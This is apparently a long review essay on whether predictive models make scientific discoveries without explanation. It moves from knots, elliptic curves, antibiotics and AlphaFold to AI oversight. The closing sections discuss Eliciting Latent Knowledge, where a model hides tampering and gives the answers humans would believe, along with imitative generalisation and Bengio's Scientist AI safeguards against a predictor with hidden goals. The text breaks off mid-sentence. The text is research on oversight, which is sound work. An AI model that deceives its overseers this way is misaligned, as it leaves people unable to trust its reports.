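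### How search exploits a predictor's errors

Real predictors make mistakes, and a search for the highest score tends to find them. Suppose a model wrongly gives a top score to one useless molecule in 100,000 and scores every other molecule correctly. A test on 10,000 random molecules has about a 90% chance of showing no error. If one molecule in ten million is excellent and a program uses the model to score ten million molecules, it will return about 100 false hits and one real one. About 99% of the molecules it selects will be useless, even though the model scores 99.999% of all molecules correctly.

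Gradient ascent may do even worse, because it follows the predicted score wherever it rises, possibly to designs unlike anything in the training data, where no measured outcomes have corrected the model. The co-folding models, for example, still placed ATP in ruined binding sites, so a drug design search that relied on them could settle on a site that binds nothing.

Designers have several defences. They can keep the search close to known examples, though they then give up much of the novelty. They can also require separately built predictors to agree, or test the best candidates in a laboratory. In the example, finding the molecule that works would take 101 tests instead of ten million. False hits therefore matter much less when a test is cheap than when it involves launching a spaceship.

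Deutsch's perfect oracle has none of these faults, so his thought experiment leaves out one of the main uses of explanation, which is catching a model's mistakes. For example, a chemist who knows that bulky amino acids have filled a binding site can reject a design that the model scores highly.

### Can prediction supply new concepts?

Search explores designs that people already know how to describe, but new theories often describe the world in new terms. Djajadikerta argues that systems trained to predict within one framework will not replace it. His main example is radio. In the mid-19th century, physicists had separate laws for different electric and magnetic effects. James Clerk Maxwell replaced them with a few equations, which also implied that waves could travel through space, including low-frequency waves that nobody had detected. These waves became the basis for radio. Djajadikerta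 says a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted such measurements perfectly without ever finding radio.

He makes the same point about cholera. The physician William Farr found that deaths in London's 1849 outbreak fell with height above the Thames, and he blamed bad air that gathered in low places. In fact, low districts had more deaths because they were closer to the contaminated river. A model trained on Farr's records could have predicted which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit hardest, but it could not have produced the idea of a waterborne microbe, because nobody had recorded anything like that.

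These examples concern models trained on existing records, but Deutsch's oracle is not limited to such records. It would correctly predict that a spark produces a current in a loop of wire across the room. A search through electrical devices could have found radio, but only if someone had asked for a current in an unconnected wire, and before Maxwell there was little reason to. The search would have been easier for cholera, because researchers could have asked the oracle to compare boiling the water with moving uphill and learned that boiling works. But the germ theory that explains cholera also led to antiseptic surgery and antibiotics, and each of these would have needed a separate search.

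Even perfect prediction cannot decide between theories that predict the same results. In Einstein's time, the physicist Hendrik Lorentz kept the idea of the ether and proposed that objects moving through it become shorter. Djajadikerta notes that Lorentz's theory and Einstein's special relativity at first fitted the known experiments about equally well. Einstein's theory proved more fruitful and led to the discovery that mass and energy are equivalent.

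One response is to have machines look for theories that are simple as well as accurate. AI Feynman, a symbolic regression program, recovered all 100 test equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software had found 71. But people had chosen the variables and already knew the equations. Simplicity can also mislead. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it, was simple but soon turned out to be wrong.

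Kaiser and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that new concepts come from new relations between old ones. Newton changed what "force" and "mass" meant by connecting them in $F = ma$, and Einstein combined space and time. They suggest that a machine could do the same if it could derive and prove mathematical statements, combine and alter concepts, and use both abilities together to make statements that measurements can test. Symbolic regression does not qualify because people fix the concepts in advance. A machine that met these conditions would output theories, so its success would not contradict Djajadikerta's claim about predictors.

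Deutsch does not rule out such a machine either. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and explained why it chose the problem and how it reached the solution. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

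### Discoveries that people cannot understand

If machines do form new concepts, people may not be able to understand them. Carter calls this the legibility problem and compares it to chess, where players trust the strongest engines even when the engines' moves make no sense to humans. He fears that discoveries could pile up unused because no laboratory or regulator can interpret them.

In a story published in *Nature* in 2000, Ted Chiang imagined a future in which human scientists no longer do original research and only interpret the work of "metahumans". *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) argues in response that science is the art of explaining nature to humans, so there can be no science beyond our language. Even under that definition, machines might still produce results that work but that nobody understands. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) raises the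 more practical concern that if scientists lost their understanding, they could no longer direct or correct research. This is close to Deutsch's point that someone has to choose the experiments.

Carter accepts that legibility is a matter of degree and notes that studying chess engines has made the best players stronger than any earlier generation. Kaiser and colleagues argue that a machine's inner workings need not matter if it states its theory in concepts that people share, just as scientists do not submit measurements of their brain activity with their papers. They add that people accept a new concept only if it refers to or modifies ones they already have. This answers Carter only if developers can get machines to state their results in such terms, and he thinks real breakthroughs may require some loss of legibility.

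Kaiser and colleagues also propose a score for how intelligible a mathematical theory is, which developers could use in training:

$$I = 1 - \frac{N_E}{N_O}$$

$N_E$ is the number of constants that come from measurement, and $N_O$ is the number of variables that stand for things in the world. Newton's law of gravity has one measured constant and four variables, so it scores 3/4. AlphaFold's score is estimated at about −2,000. A serious flaw is that the score counts a whole table of network weights as a single constant. A plain network with one hidden layer that links two variables scores −1, which is classed as highly intelligible, even if the network has a million parameters. A developer who trained a model for a high score might end up with a wide, shallow network that nobody can read.

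### Mistaking prediction for understanding

Scientists with a very accurate model may also overestimate how deeply they understand the phenomenon it predicts. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes this illusion and two others. Researchers may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. They may also treat the tools as objective, although the tools reflect their training data and their developers' outlook.

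In experiments, people who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for knowledge of their own. Students who answered test questions with AI help also overestimated what they knew. Scientists who use predictive models could plausibly make the same mistake, but these experiments did not test that.

Some evidence suggests that research is narrowing. Djajadikerta cites a study of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish more and are cited more, but that research using AI covers a range of topics about 5% narrower. He thinks AI draws researchers to problems with plenty of data, but researchers who already work on such problems may also be more likely to use AI. The figure also doesn't show whether scientists are unaware of the narrowing, as they would have to be if they were under an illusion.

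Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that the tension between prediction and explanation is older than AI, and that some uses of AI carry little risk, such as generating code that a scientist could have written herself. A good predictor can also expose an illusion of understanding. A scientist who thinks she understands a phenomenon can write down what she expects from a new experiment and compare it with the model's prediction. She has to do this before seeing the prediction, because almost any result can seem obvious afterwards.

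*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) argues that institutions can go wrong even when nobody is under an illusion. They may record a complete-looking text as a successful interpretation even though every reader knows that a model produced it by predicting words. A researcher's overconfidence need not do the same damage if she labels the output a candidate interpretation and records the counterexamples and the conditions for withdrawing it.

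## Which discoveries have come from predictive models, with and without explanation?

Scientists have made discoveries with predictive models far less accurate than Deutsch's oracle. Some first worked out what a model's predictions depended on, while others just tested its best suggestions. The clearest cases where explanation came first are from pure mathematics, where a proof can settle whether the resulting idea is true.

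### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians describe knots with invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop without cutting it. One invariant, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others come from hyperbolic geometry, which gives the space around most knots a definite shape and volume. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) asked whether a knot's geometry is related to its signature.

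A small neural network trained to predict a knot's signature from geometric measurements was right for 78% of held-out knots, compared with a baseline of 25%. It was never off by more than 2, the smallest possible error because signatures are always even.

The accuracy suggested that a relationship existed but did not show what it was. Davies and colleagues therefore measured how much the network's loss responded to a small change in each input. Three numbers stood out, and a new network that received only those three did equally well. They describe a surface that surrounds the knot like a tube and unrolls into a parallelogram. One side, $\lambda$, corresponds to a trip along the knot and the other, $\mu$, to a trip around it. ($\lambda$ is an ordinary number and $\mu$ a complex one, which makes three numbers in all.) The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope,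 which measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle:

$$\text{slope}(K) = \mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$$

A linear model that used only the slope also predicted the signature 78% of the time. The slope is usually close to twice the signature. For example, one knot with 12 crossings has a slope of about −18.6 and a signature of −8.

The researchers then conjectured that the gap between the two is limited by the volume of the space around the knot:

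$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\text{vol}(K) + c_2$$

This conjecture is false, although several large datasets supported it. The researchers found counterexamples by generating about 36,000 knots of a special form. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) shows why such knots exist. Giving $q$ full twists to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction changes the slope by about $-9q$ and twice the signature by about $-8q$. The gap between the two therefore grows with every twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit.

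The theorem they eventually proved includes another measurement, the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot has a very narrow part:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

The injectivity radius had been among the network's next most important inputs, so the attribution may have helped with the correction too. The proof doesn't involve the network. It constructs a surface whose edge is the knot, limits how complicated that surface can be, and applies an older theorem for calculating the signature from such a surface.

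The computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks the neural network contributed little. He points out in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021) that the problem had millions of examples and only about twelve inputs, three of which mattered. Conventional statistics would probably have found the same relationship. The mathematicians chose the candidate measurements, invented the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof.

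This is a good objection to the claim that the discovery needed deep learning, but it doesn't show that explanation was unimportant. A statistician with a simpler model would still have had to ask which inputs it relied on. Mathematicians can already calculate a knot's signature exactly, so the model was valuable only for what they could learn from how it made its predictions.

### A pattern in very large graphs

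The same team used attribution on a problem for which Davis thinks deep learning did matter. The problem concerns orderings of $N$ objects. Any suitable pair of orderings has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which is important in the mathematics of symmetry, and a graph called a Bruhat interval. The graph's points are the orderings between the two, and its edges are swaps of two objects. According to a conjecture about 40 years old, one can calculate the polynomial from the graph alone, without knowing which swap each edge represents.

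The largest graphs in the study had 362,880 points, too many for anyone to grasp by looking. Davies and colleagues trained a network on about 24,000 graphs to predict the polynomial's coefficients. Davis reports accuracies of 63% to 98%, depending on the coefficient. They rose to between 95.6% and 99% when the researchers supplied a part of the graph that earlier work had suggested was important.

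Attribution then showed which parts of each graph affected the predictions most. Swaps that involved the first or last object appeared in those parts more often than expected, even though the network had not received the labels that identify the swaps. This unanticipated pattern led the mathematicians to split each graph into two simpler pieces, and they proved that a particular split of this kind always gives the polynomial through a simple formula.

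They also conjectured that every such split works, which would settle the old conjecture for these arrangements. They checked about 3 million graphs and more than 130,000 larger ones by computer and found no counterexample, but they did not prove the new conjecture. Given the false start with knots, this evidence is encouraging but far from conclusive.

In both projects the explanation showed the mathematicians where to look, but not how the network computed its answer. Bilodeau and colleagues found that attributions can do no better than guessing on some questions about a model. This was less of a risk for Davies and colleagues because they retrained their models to see whether the same features stood out, and then relied on proofs.

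### Waves in elliptic curves

Mathematicians discovered "murmurations" in elliptic curves while trying to find out why a classifier worked so well. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as $y^2 + y = x^3 - x$. A curve has rank 0 if it has finitely many solutions in fractions. If it has infinitely many, its rank is a positive whole number that measures how large the set of solutions is. No known method is guaranteed to find the rank of every curve.

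It is much easier to count solutions using remainders. For a prime number $p$, one counts the pairs $(x, y)$ from 0 to $p-1$ for which both sides of the equation leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. The curve above has 16 such pairs for $p = 11$. Mathematicians record the count as

$$a_p = p - \text{number of pairs}$$

so here $a_{11} = -5$. In the 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer conjectured a connection between these numbers and the rank. Curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions, and so more negative values of $a_p$.

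In 2020 Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver trained models to predict the rank from a long list of $a_p$ values. One, a logistic regression, used a weighted sum of these values. He, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Murmurations* that this model separated curves of rank 0 from curves of rank 1 with a precision of 0.961. According to Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024), Lee then asked an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov, to find out why the models did so well. Pozdnyakov took about 10,000 curves with similar conductors (a measure of a curve's complexity) and averaged $a_p$ separately for the two ranks. When Pozdnyakov plotted the averages for each prime, the two sets of points formed waves.

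The averages in a small example from He and colleagues show why this was surprising. They took curves with conductors between 200 and 400 and separated those of even rank from those of odd rank:

| Prime | Average $a_p$, even rank | Average $a_p$, odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.770 | −2.263 |
| 53 | −1.484 | 1.505 |
| 97 | 0.703 | −1.789 |

At the primes 13 and 97, the curves of odd rank have more solutions on average than those of even rank, as mathematicians would expect, but at 53 they have fewer. This alternation also appears for curves with much larger conductors, stretched over larger primes. Andrew Sutherland of MIT later confirmed the pattern with more than a billion curves.

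The averages explained how a weighted sum could separate the ranks, but not why the waves exist. In October 2023 Nina Zubrilina, then a doctoral student at Princeton, proved an exact formula for the waves in modular forms, functions closely related to elliptic curves. Other mathematicians have since proved similar results for other objects. Yang-Hui He and colleagues say the meaning of the pattern is still under investigation.

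More advanced explanation methods would probably not have led to the discovery. Researchers later applied saliency methods to neural networks trained on the same kind of data and could detect the murmurations, but the strongest signals came from Mestre–Nagao sums, weighted sums of $a_p$ that mathematicians already used to estimate the rank. Attribution highlights whatever a model relies on most, and in a well-studied field experts may already know it.

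Luck also helped, because the team's database listed curves by conductor, and in almost any other order the waves would have disappeared. Experts usually rescale $a_p$ in a way that makes the waves smaller, and according to Quanta Magazine, Oliver doubts that the team would have found them without Pozdnyakov's inexperience. The calculations are simple enough that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer could have spotted the pattern in their own data in the 1950s, but nobody did until a successful prediction gave someone a reason to look.

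### Antibiotics found with and without explanation

In drug discovery, a prediction can be useful even if nobody explains it, because researchers want the molecule itself. The antibiotic candidate halicin is the best-known example. According to *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry*, researchers trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules to predict whether a molecule stops *E. coli* from growing, then used it to rank the molecules in several chemical libraries. They selected high-ranking molecules that looked unlike existing antibiotics and showed no apparent toxicity, and tested them on bacteria.

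*Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* reports that halicin, a known enzyme inhibitor, killed a wide range of bacteria in the laboratory and also worked in animals. The researchers also screened 107 million molecules from another library and found eight more antibacterial compounds, two of them potent against many species. They did not need to know why the network ranked halicin highly. Experiments showed that halicin works by removing the difference in acidity across the bacterial cell membrane, which bacteria use as a source of energy.

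A similar search produced abaucin. *Addressing antimicrobial resistance* describes how researchers screened 7,500 molecules against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and resists many drugs. They trained a network on the results and used it to look for active molecules with new structures.

A team from MIT and Harvard later added explanations to this kind of search. They measured how 39,312 compounds affected the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and human cells, and trained networks to predict both effects for another 12,076,365 compounds. For promising compounds, they calculated "rationales", the parts of the molecule that the network scored highly for antibacterial activity. They grouped compounds that shared a rationale into possible structural classes.

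The team tested 283 compounds. Those that stopped *S. aureus* came disproportionately from the classes suggested by the rationales. One class worked against bacteria resistant to the antibiotics methicillin and vancomycin, and reduced skin and thigh infections in mice. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, team member Felix Wong says there is fairly strong evidence that these compounds attack the proton motive force, the energy that bacteria store across their membranes. The difference in acidity that halicin removes is one part of that force.

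The searches with and without explanation therefore led to drugs with related mechanisms, and in both cases researchers learned the mechanism from experiments on bacteria. A rationale shows which part of a molecule the network's prediction depends on, but does not show how the molecule affects membranes. It is useful because it suggests a group of molecules that share that part. Chemists can keep the shared part and change the rest, for example to make the drug less toxic, which is harder when they have only one high-ranking molecule.

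We can't tell from these projects how large that advantage is, because the team that used rationales also had about 17 times as many training examples as the halicin team and studied a different bacterium. None of these results shows that a drug works in patients. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, note that around 90% of candidate molecules in traditional drug development fail before or during the first phase of human trials.

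All these searches depended on human knowledge of what makes a good antibiotic. People chose which bacteria to target, treated slower bacterial growth as a sign of success, and rejected molecules that might harm human cells. They also looked for new structures because bacteria are less likely to resist a drug unlike those they have already encountered.

### AlphaFold as a first guess

Biologists also use AlphaFold without explaining the network. They can build a discovery on one of its predictions if an experiment later corrects the prediction, as happens in X-ray crystallography. A biologist shines X-rays through a protein crystal and records a pattern of spots. To find where the electrons are, she has to calculate

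$$\rho(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{\mathbf{h}} |F_{\mathbf{h}}|\, e^{i\varphi_{\mathbf{h}}}\, e^{-2\pi i\, \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{x}}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of electrons at the point $\mathbf{x}$, $V$ is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, and each $\mathbf{h}$ labels one spot. The brightness of a spot gives $|F_{\mathbf{h}}|$, but the detector can't record the phase $\varphi_{\mathbf{h}}$, which says how the waves line up. Without phases she can't calculate the density.

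One solution is to borrow phases from a similar structure. The biologist fits AlphaFold's prediction into the crystal, calculates the phases it would produce, and combines them with the measured brightness of the spots. If the prediction is roughly right, the resulting map shows its errors. She corrects the structure, calculates better phases and repeats the process. Because borrowed phases can make a wrong structure look right, she also leaves a small share of the spots out of the fitting and checks whether the final structure predicts them.

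This method worked for nearly all of a set of difficult structures. The finished structure is based on the X-ray data and the physics of diffraction, so nobody has to know how AlphaFold made its prediction. The work also depends on human knowledge, since biologists choose the protein and use established theory to turn the diffraction spots into a map.

The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that AlphaFold doesn't help people understand proteins and replaces the step in which they would have gained that understanding. That may be true for someone who only wants a structure. But a biologist can use an accurate structure to work out how a protein binds to its target or why a mutation disables it, even if nobody can explain the prediction.

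Relying on a prediction without testing it by experiment is riskier. Abduljalil and colleagues list predicting structures and judging whether a protein would make a good drug target among the uses of deep learning in the search for antibiotics. They advise researchers to apply such methods judiciously. One reason for caution is that some co-folding models still placed ligands in binding sites that had been disrupted.

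### Searching for new particles

Particle physicists have used machine learning both to look for something that theory predicted and to look for anything unusual. Before physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, the Standard Model, a theory of particle physics, already described how the particle should decay. They trained algorithms to separate those rare decays from common events that look similar. *AI's black box problem*, by the science writer Malone, cites a review which estimated that physicists would have needed 15% to 125% more data to reach the same sensitivity without machine learning. The models made the search faster, and the explanation that mattered was the theory of the Higgs boson.

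In newer searches, algorithms learn what ordinary collisions look like and flag any that differ. The ATLAS collaboration at CERN reported in 2024 that one such search found no significant departure from the Standard Model. Malone says these methods have not yet revealed a new particle. This may be because it is hard to search without a theory of what to look for, or because the data contain nothing new.

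If an algorithm flagged a group of strange collisions, physicists would need to know whether a new particle or a faulty detector had produced them. They could find out by repeating the measurement with another detector or checking the equipment. The theoretical physicist David Sutherland told Malone that he considers reproducibility more important than interpretability.

### Was explanation necessary?

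Explanation was necessary when the discovery was a general statement. To get from a network that predicts a knot's signature correctly 78% of the time to a theorem, or from a list of predicted ranks to murmurations, mathematicians had to identify a relationship that they could then try to prove. When the discovery was an object, such as halicin or a protein structure, an unexplained prediction followed by an experiment was enough.

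Davis's argument about knots and the simplicity of the murmurations both suggest, however, that mathematicians could have found those relationships without explaining the model, by exploring the data directly. Explaining the model directed their attention to a small part of a large dataset. This probably saved time, but nobody has measured how much.

*Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (Mengaldo, 2024) proposes a general method based on this idea. Scientists would find out which data an accurate model relies on, compare this with what experts consider important, and investigate the differences. Mengaldo requires the explanations to be accurate, reproducible and understandable. He also assumes that the model has learned causes and not just correlations, and warns that scientists could otherwise waste time on false leads. The orbit experiments showed that accurate predictions don't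 guarantee that a model has learned causes. Mengaldo's examples, which use heartbeat recordings and weather data, are thought experiments, so they don't show how often the method would succeed.

Published discoveries can't show that either, because laboratories rarely publish interpretations that led nowhere. Suppose 200 laboratories interpret a model and four discover something, while 50 laboratories test a model's top predictions directly and three discover something. A reader of the journals sees four discoveries with explanation and three without, although direct testing succeeded three times as often. Davis adds that the researchers in the knot project had an incentive to emphasize AI, because its involvement had brought them far more attention than the mathematics alone would have.

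An experiment that randomly assigned scientists to work with or without explanations would provide better evidence, but no one appears to have run one. Antibiotic discovery would be a good subject. Teams of chemists could receive the same trained model and enough money to test 200 molecules each. One group would see only the model's scores, another would also see its rationales, and a third would see randomly chosen parts of the molecules presented as rationales. The researchers could then count how many active molecules each group found and how many structural classes these belonged to. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether true explanations help or whether chemists make more varied choices whenever they have something to think about.

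### Does explanation make discoveries more general?

The article in The Transmitter argues that understanding carries over to new problems in a way that prediction alone does not. It gives the example of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who discovered that some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. This discovery led to a general account of how the brain builds complex features from simple ones, and it inspired the convolutional neural networks used to recognize images. A table of each cell's response to each picture would probably not have done the same.

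The mathematical cases fit this argument. The knot theorem applies to every hyperbolic knot, including kinds on which the network had never been tested, and it gives information about four-dimensional surfaces that the network was not trained to predict. Murmurations also appear in several other families of mathematical objects. But people established this generality through work they did after explaining the model. The first explanation of the knot data led to a conjecture that was too general, and people found the mistake only by searching for counterexamples.

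An unexplained discovery can also prove more general than expected. A network trained on *E. coli* data identified halicin, and researchers found by testing it that it was also very effective against the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. An explanation can suggest which tests are worth trying, which matters most when each test is expensive.

### Do predictive models narrow research?

Predictive models could lead scientists as a group to study fewer subjects, even if the models help individual projects. The study of 41 million papers that Djajadikerta cites found that research using AI covered a slightly narrower range of topics, but it doesn't show whether explaining the models would widen that range.

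The narrower range could also have a more favourable interpretation, since researchers naturally gather around a new discovery. He and colleagues cite more than a dozen papers that followed the discovery of murmurations, and a study of topics would count them as a cluster even though their subject did not exist before 2022. One could test whether AI itself causes narrowing by following researchers before and after they adopt it and comparing them with similar colleagues who do not.

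The effect probably depends on what people use the models to find. A model that ranks molecules by predicted activity may rank those that resemble known antibiotics higher, since these are the active examples it learned from. The researchers who found halicin avoided this by rejecting molecules that were too similar to known antibiotics, which did not require an explanation of the network.

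## How can people supervise a predictor that knows more than they do?

When a neural network ranked halicin highly, researchers could test whether the compound killed bacteria. Supervision is harder when people can check only part of the outcome. The model may then contain information that would change their minds but does not appear in its outputs.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A camera watches the diamond, and a computer controls the vault's locks and machinery. From the camera's latest images and a proposed sequence of actions, a predictive model predicts what the camera will show if the computer carries out those actions. The computer searches for a sequence whose predicted video people would approve of. Many sequences are too complicated for people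 to follow, so people judge them only by the predicted video.

Such a search could find a sequence that lets a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The model would correctly predict a video that shows the diamond in place, but to do so it must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, and they ask how to train a model to report it.

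Extra cameras would help, but an elaborate enough plan could fool them all. Another approach is to add a second output to the network, a "reporter" that uses the model's internal values to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

The difficulty is that two very different reporters would do equally well in training. Write $s$ for the model's internal values and $v$ for the predicted video. A direct translator computes $t(s)$, which means that it works out from the internal values where the diamond will be. A human simulator computes $h(v)$, the answer a person would give after watching the video. People are right about all the training cases, so

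$$t(s) = h(v) = \text{the correct answer}$$

and both reporters have the same loss. If the thief's picture fools people, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two reporters, just as it could not distinguish the two genes whose activity was always identical. People could stage thefts that the camera doesn't reveal and label them truthfully, but they can only use tricks they have thought of, and a reporter could still give the right answers by simulating a person who knows those tricks. If people mislabel some of the training cases, training will even favour the reporter that simulates a person, because it reproduces their mistakes.

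Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they test each proposal by trying to describe a conceivable model for which it would fail. They found such counterexamples both for richer training data and for penalties meant to favour honest reporters. The Alignment Research Center then held a competition, evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people, and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, described the problem as unsolved in the worst case but added that such failures may not come up in practice. Counterexamples show only that a method could fail, so experiments are needed to find out how often real networks become simulators. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, which looks for signs that a model has reached a familiar prediction for an unfamiliar reason.

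### Imitative generalisation

A trained network may generalise to new cases in ways people would reject. In imitative generalisation, an idea from Paul Christiano, people decide how to generalise, and a machine searches for a hypothesis that helps them do it. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version of the idea using photographs of dogs.

Suppose every husky in a labelled collection of photographs, $D$, is on snow, while some huskies in a new, unlabelled collection, $D'$, are on grass. A network trained on $D$ may learn that a white lower half means a husky. This shortcut works perfectly on $D$ but fails on $D'$. People who know what dogs are would find the rule absurd, even if they had never heard of huskies.

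The method looks for a text $z$ with instructions for labelling the photographs. It chooses the text with the highest score:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)\Big]$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the instructions before they see the labelled photographs. $P_H(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability they would give to the label $y$ for the photograph $x$ if they assumed that the instructions were true. If these judgements were consistent probabilities, $z^*$ would be the most probable hypothesis by Bayes' rule. The procedure has five steps:

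1. People judge the plausibility of some candidate instructions and how well they fit some of the labelled photographs.
2. Two networks learn to imitate these judgements, because the search needs far more of them than people could make.
3. A program searches for the best $z$. When it reaches new kinds of instructions, people judge some of those too, and the two networks train again.
4. People use the winning instructions to label a sample of $D'$.
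5. Another network learns to imitate those labels and then labels the rest of $D'$.

The last network works on the same kind of photographs it trained on, so it faces no distribution shift.

To see how the score works, suppose $D$ has 100 photographs. One candidate is "huskies look like fluffy wolves", which people give a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. Some dogs are hard to make out, so people using this rule give each correct label a probability of 0.96. The other candidate is "huskies are the dogs on snow", which people give a prior probability of 1 in 10 million. Snow is easy to see, so this rule gives each correct label 0.99. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

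| Instructions | Log prior | Fit to 100 photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies look like fluffy wolves | −6.9 | −4.1 | −11.0 |
| Huskies are the dogs on snow | −16.1 | −1.0 | −17.1 |

The wolf rule wins although it fits slightly worse. But the prior counts only once, while the fit counts for every photograph, so the snow rule would win with more than about 300 photographs. A third candidate is that huskies look like fluffy wolves and this collection happens to show them all on snow. It fits $D$ as well as the snow rule and is more plausible, so it beats the snow rule however large the collection is. It also leads people to label a wolf-like dog on grass correctly. The search therefore has to cover how the photographers collected the data as well as what huskies look like.

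In imitative generalisation, a hypothesis $z$ scores well only if people can use it to make good predictions. For the vault, $z$ would describe how thieves, machinery and cameras behave, and people who used it to predict the video could also see that the diamond had gone. This works only if $z$ contains what the predictor has learned about tampering. It would be simpler to ask a network for an explanation with each prediction and reject explanations that sound wrong, but nothing would then connect the explanation to the network's actual calculation.

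### Hypotheses too large to judge

*Imitative Generalisation* presents the idea as a research proposal with serious open questions. For a hard problem, the instructions might be too long for anyone to read. AI assistants could find the relevant passages or debate them in front of a person, but people would then have to trust the assistants. Searching for better instructions is also slow, because text has no gradient to show which small change would improve it.

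A larger obstacle is that some knowledge may be impossible to express in words. The post gives protein folding as an example, and nobody has yet turned AlphaFold's parameters into instructions a biologist could follow.

The hypothesis could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. If a unit is labelled "pointed ears", a person can use it without knowing how it works. But the labels have to be true, and a unit that detects snow would fit $D$ just as well if it were labelled "husky". A person might catch this mistake by noticing that the units for ears and tails don't affect the "husky" unit. This would be difficult in a large network, since language models have described features of random networks about as convincingly as those of trained ones.

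People may also be bad judges of plausibility. They often misjudge single scientific claims, and a hypothesis about biology might contain thousands of claims that depend on one another. A defender can reply that people only have to say which of two versions is more plausible, that every method of learning needs some prior, and that people could rely on a network's inductive bias instead if they thought it was more reliable than their judgement. This is fair, but it doesn't help people recognise when their judgement is less reliable.

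### Bengio's Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a predictor that averages over many theories instead of choosing one. For a possible event $y$ and data $D$,

$$P(y \mid D) = \sum_W P(W \mid D)\, P(y \mid W), \qquad P(W \mid D) \propto P_0(W)\, P(D \mid W)$$

where each $W$ is a causal theory of the world and the prior $P_0$ favours short theories, as in Solomonoff induction. Averaging makes the predictor more cautious. Suppose one theory has a probability of 90% and implies that a new chemical is harmless, while another has 10% and implies a 50% chance of serious harm. The most probable theory puts the risk at zero, but the average is 5%.

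The system cannot add up every possible theory, so it has to approximate the sum. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes the design as a world model, which learns theories, and an inference engine. It says that Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks for both. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, divide the system into a generator, which proposes statements that might explain the data or bear on a question, and an estimator, which assigns them probabilities. It is acceptable for the generator to propose misleading arguments sometimes, as long as the estimator judges them neutrally.

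The training data also separate verified facts from reported claims. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as a claim made by a particular source at a particular time. If the internet filled with pages saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model might learn to repeat the claim, while the Scientist AI should learn only that many pages make it.

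A user gets the system's own estimate by asking about the fact rather than about what people say. Training prepares the estimator for such questions. If a record shows that an author called a compound toxic, the generator must propose "the compound is toxic" as one possible explanation, and the estimator must give it a probability. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie, although he accepts that this does not fully solve the vault problem.

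"The compound is toxic" could still come to mean "informed people believe the compound is toxic", which would make the estimator a human simulator. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, expect training to favour the literal meaning, because one fact can explain measurements, translations and many people's statements at once, whereas a theory without the fact has to account for each statement separately.

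This is plausible for toxicity, which laboratories measure, but less convincing for the vault, because beliefs are the direct cause of what people say. If everyone has been fooled and no measurement contradicts their belief, "people believe the diamond is there" explains the records better than any statement about the diamond itself. Bengio and colleagues treat the literal meaning as an assumption that experiments should test.

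### The safety case of July 2026

LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit developing the Scientist AI, released Bengio and colleagues' paper in July 2026. The paper addresses the risk that training might produce a predictor that has a hidden goal and chooses its answers for their effects. The design has two defences against this risk.

One method is consequence-invariant training, in which the predictor learns from a fixed set of data and is never rewarded for what happens after people act on its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on future events, and developers also cannot keep whichever version of the predictor turned out to have the best effects on the world. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of actions, including those of its own answers.

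The other defence is a guardrail, a separate program that can withhold an answer. For a harm $H$ that the designers specify, it asks the predictor for the probability of $H$ if the answer goes out, $p_1$, and if it does not, $p_0$. It withholds the answer if
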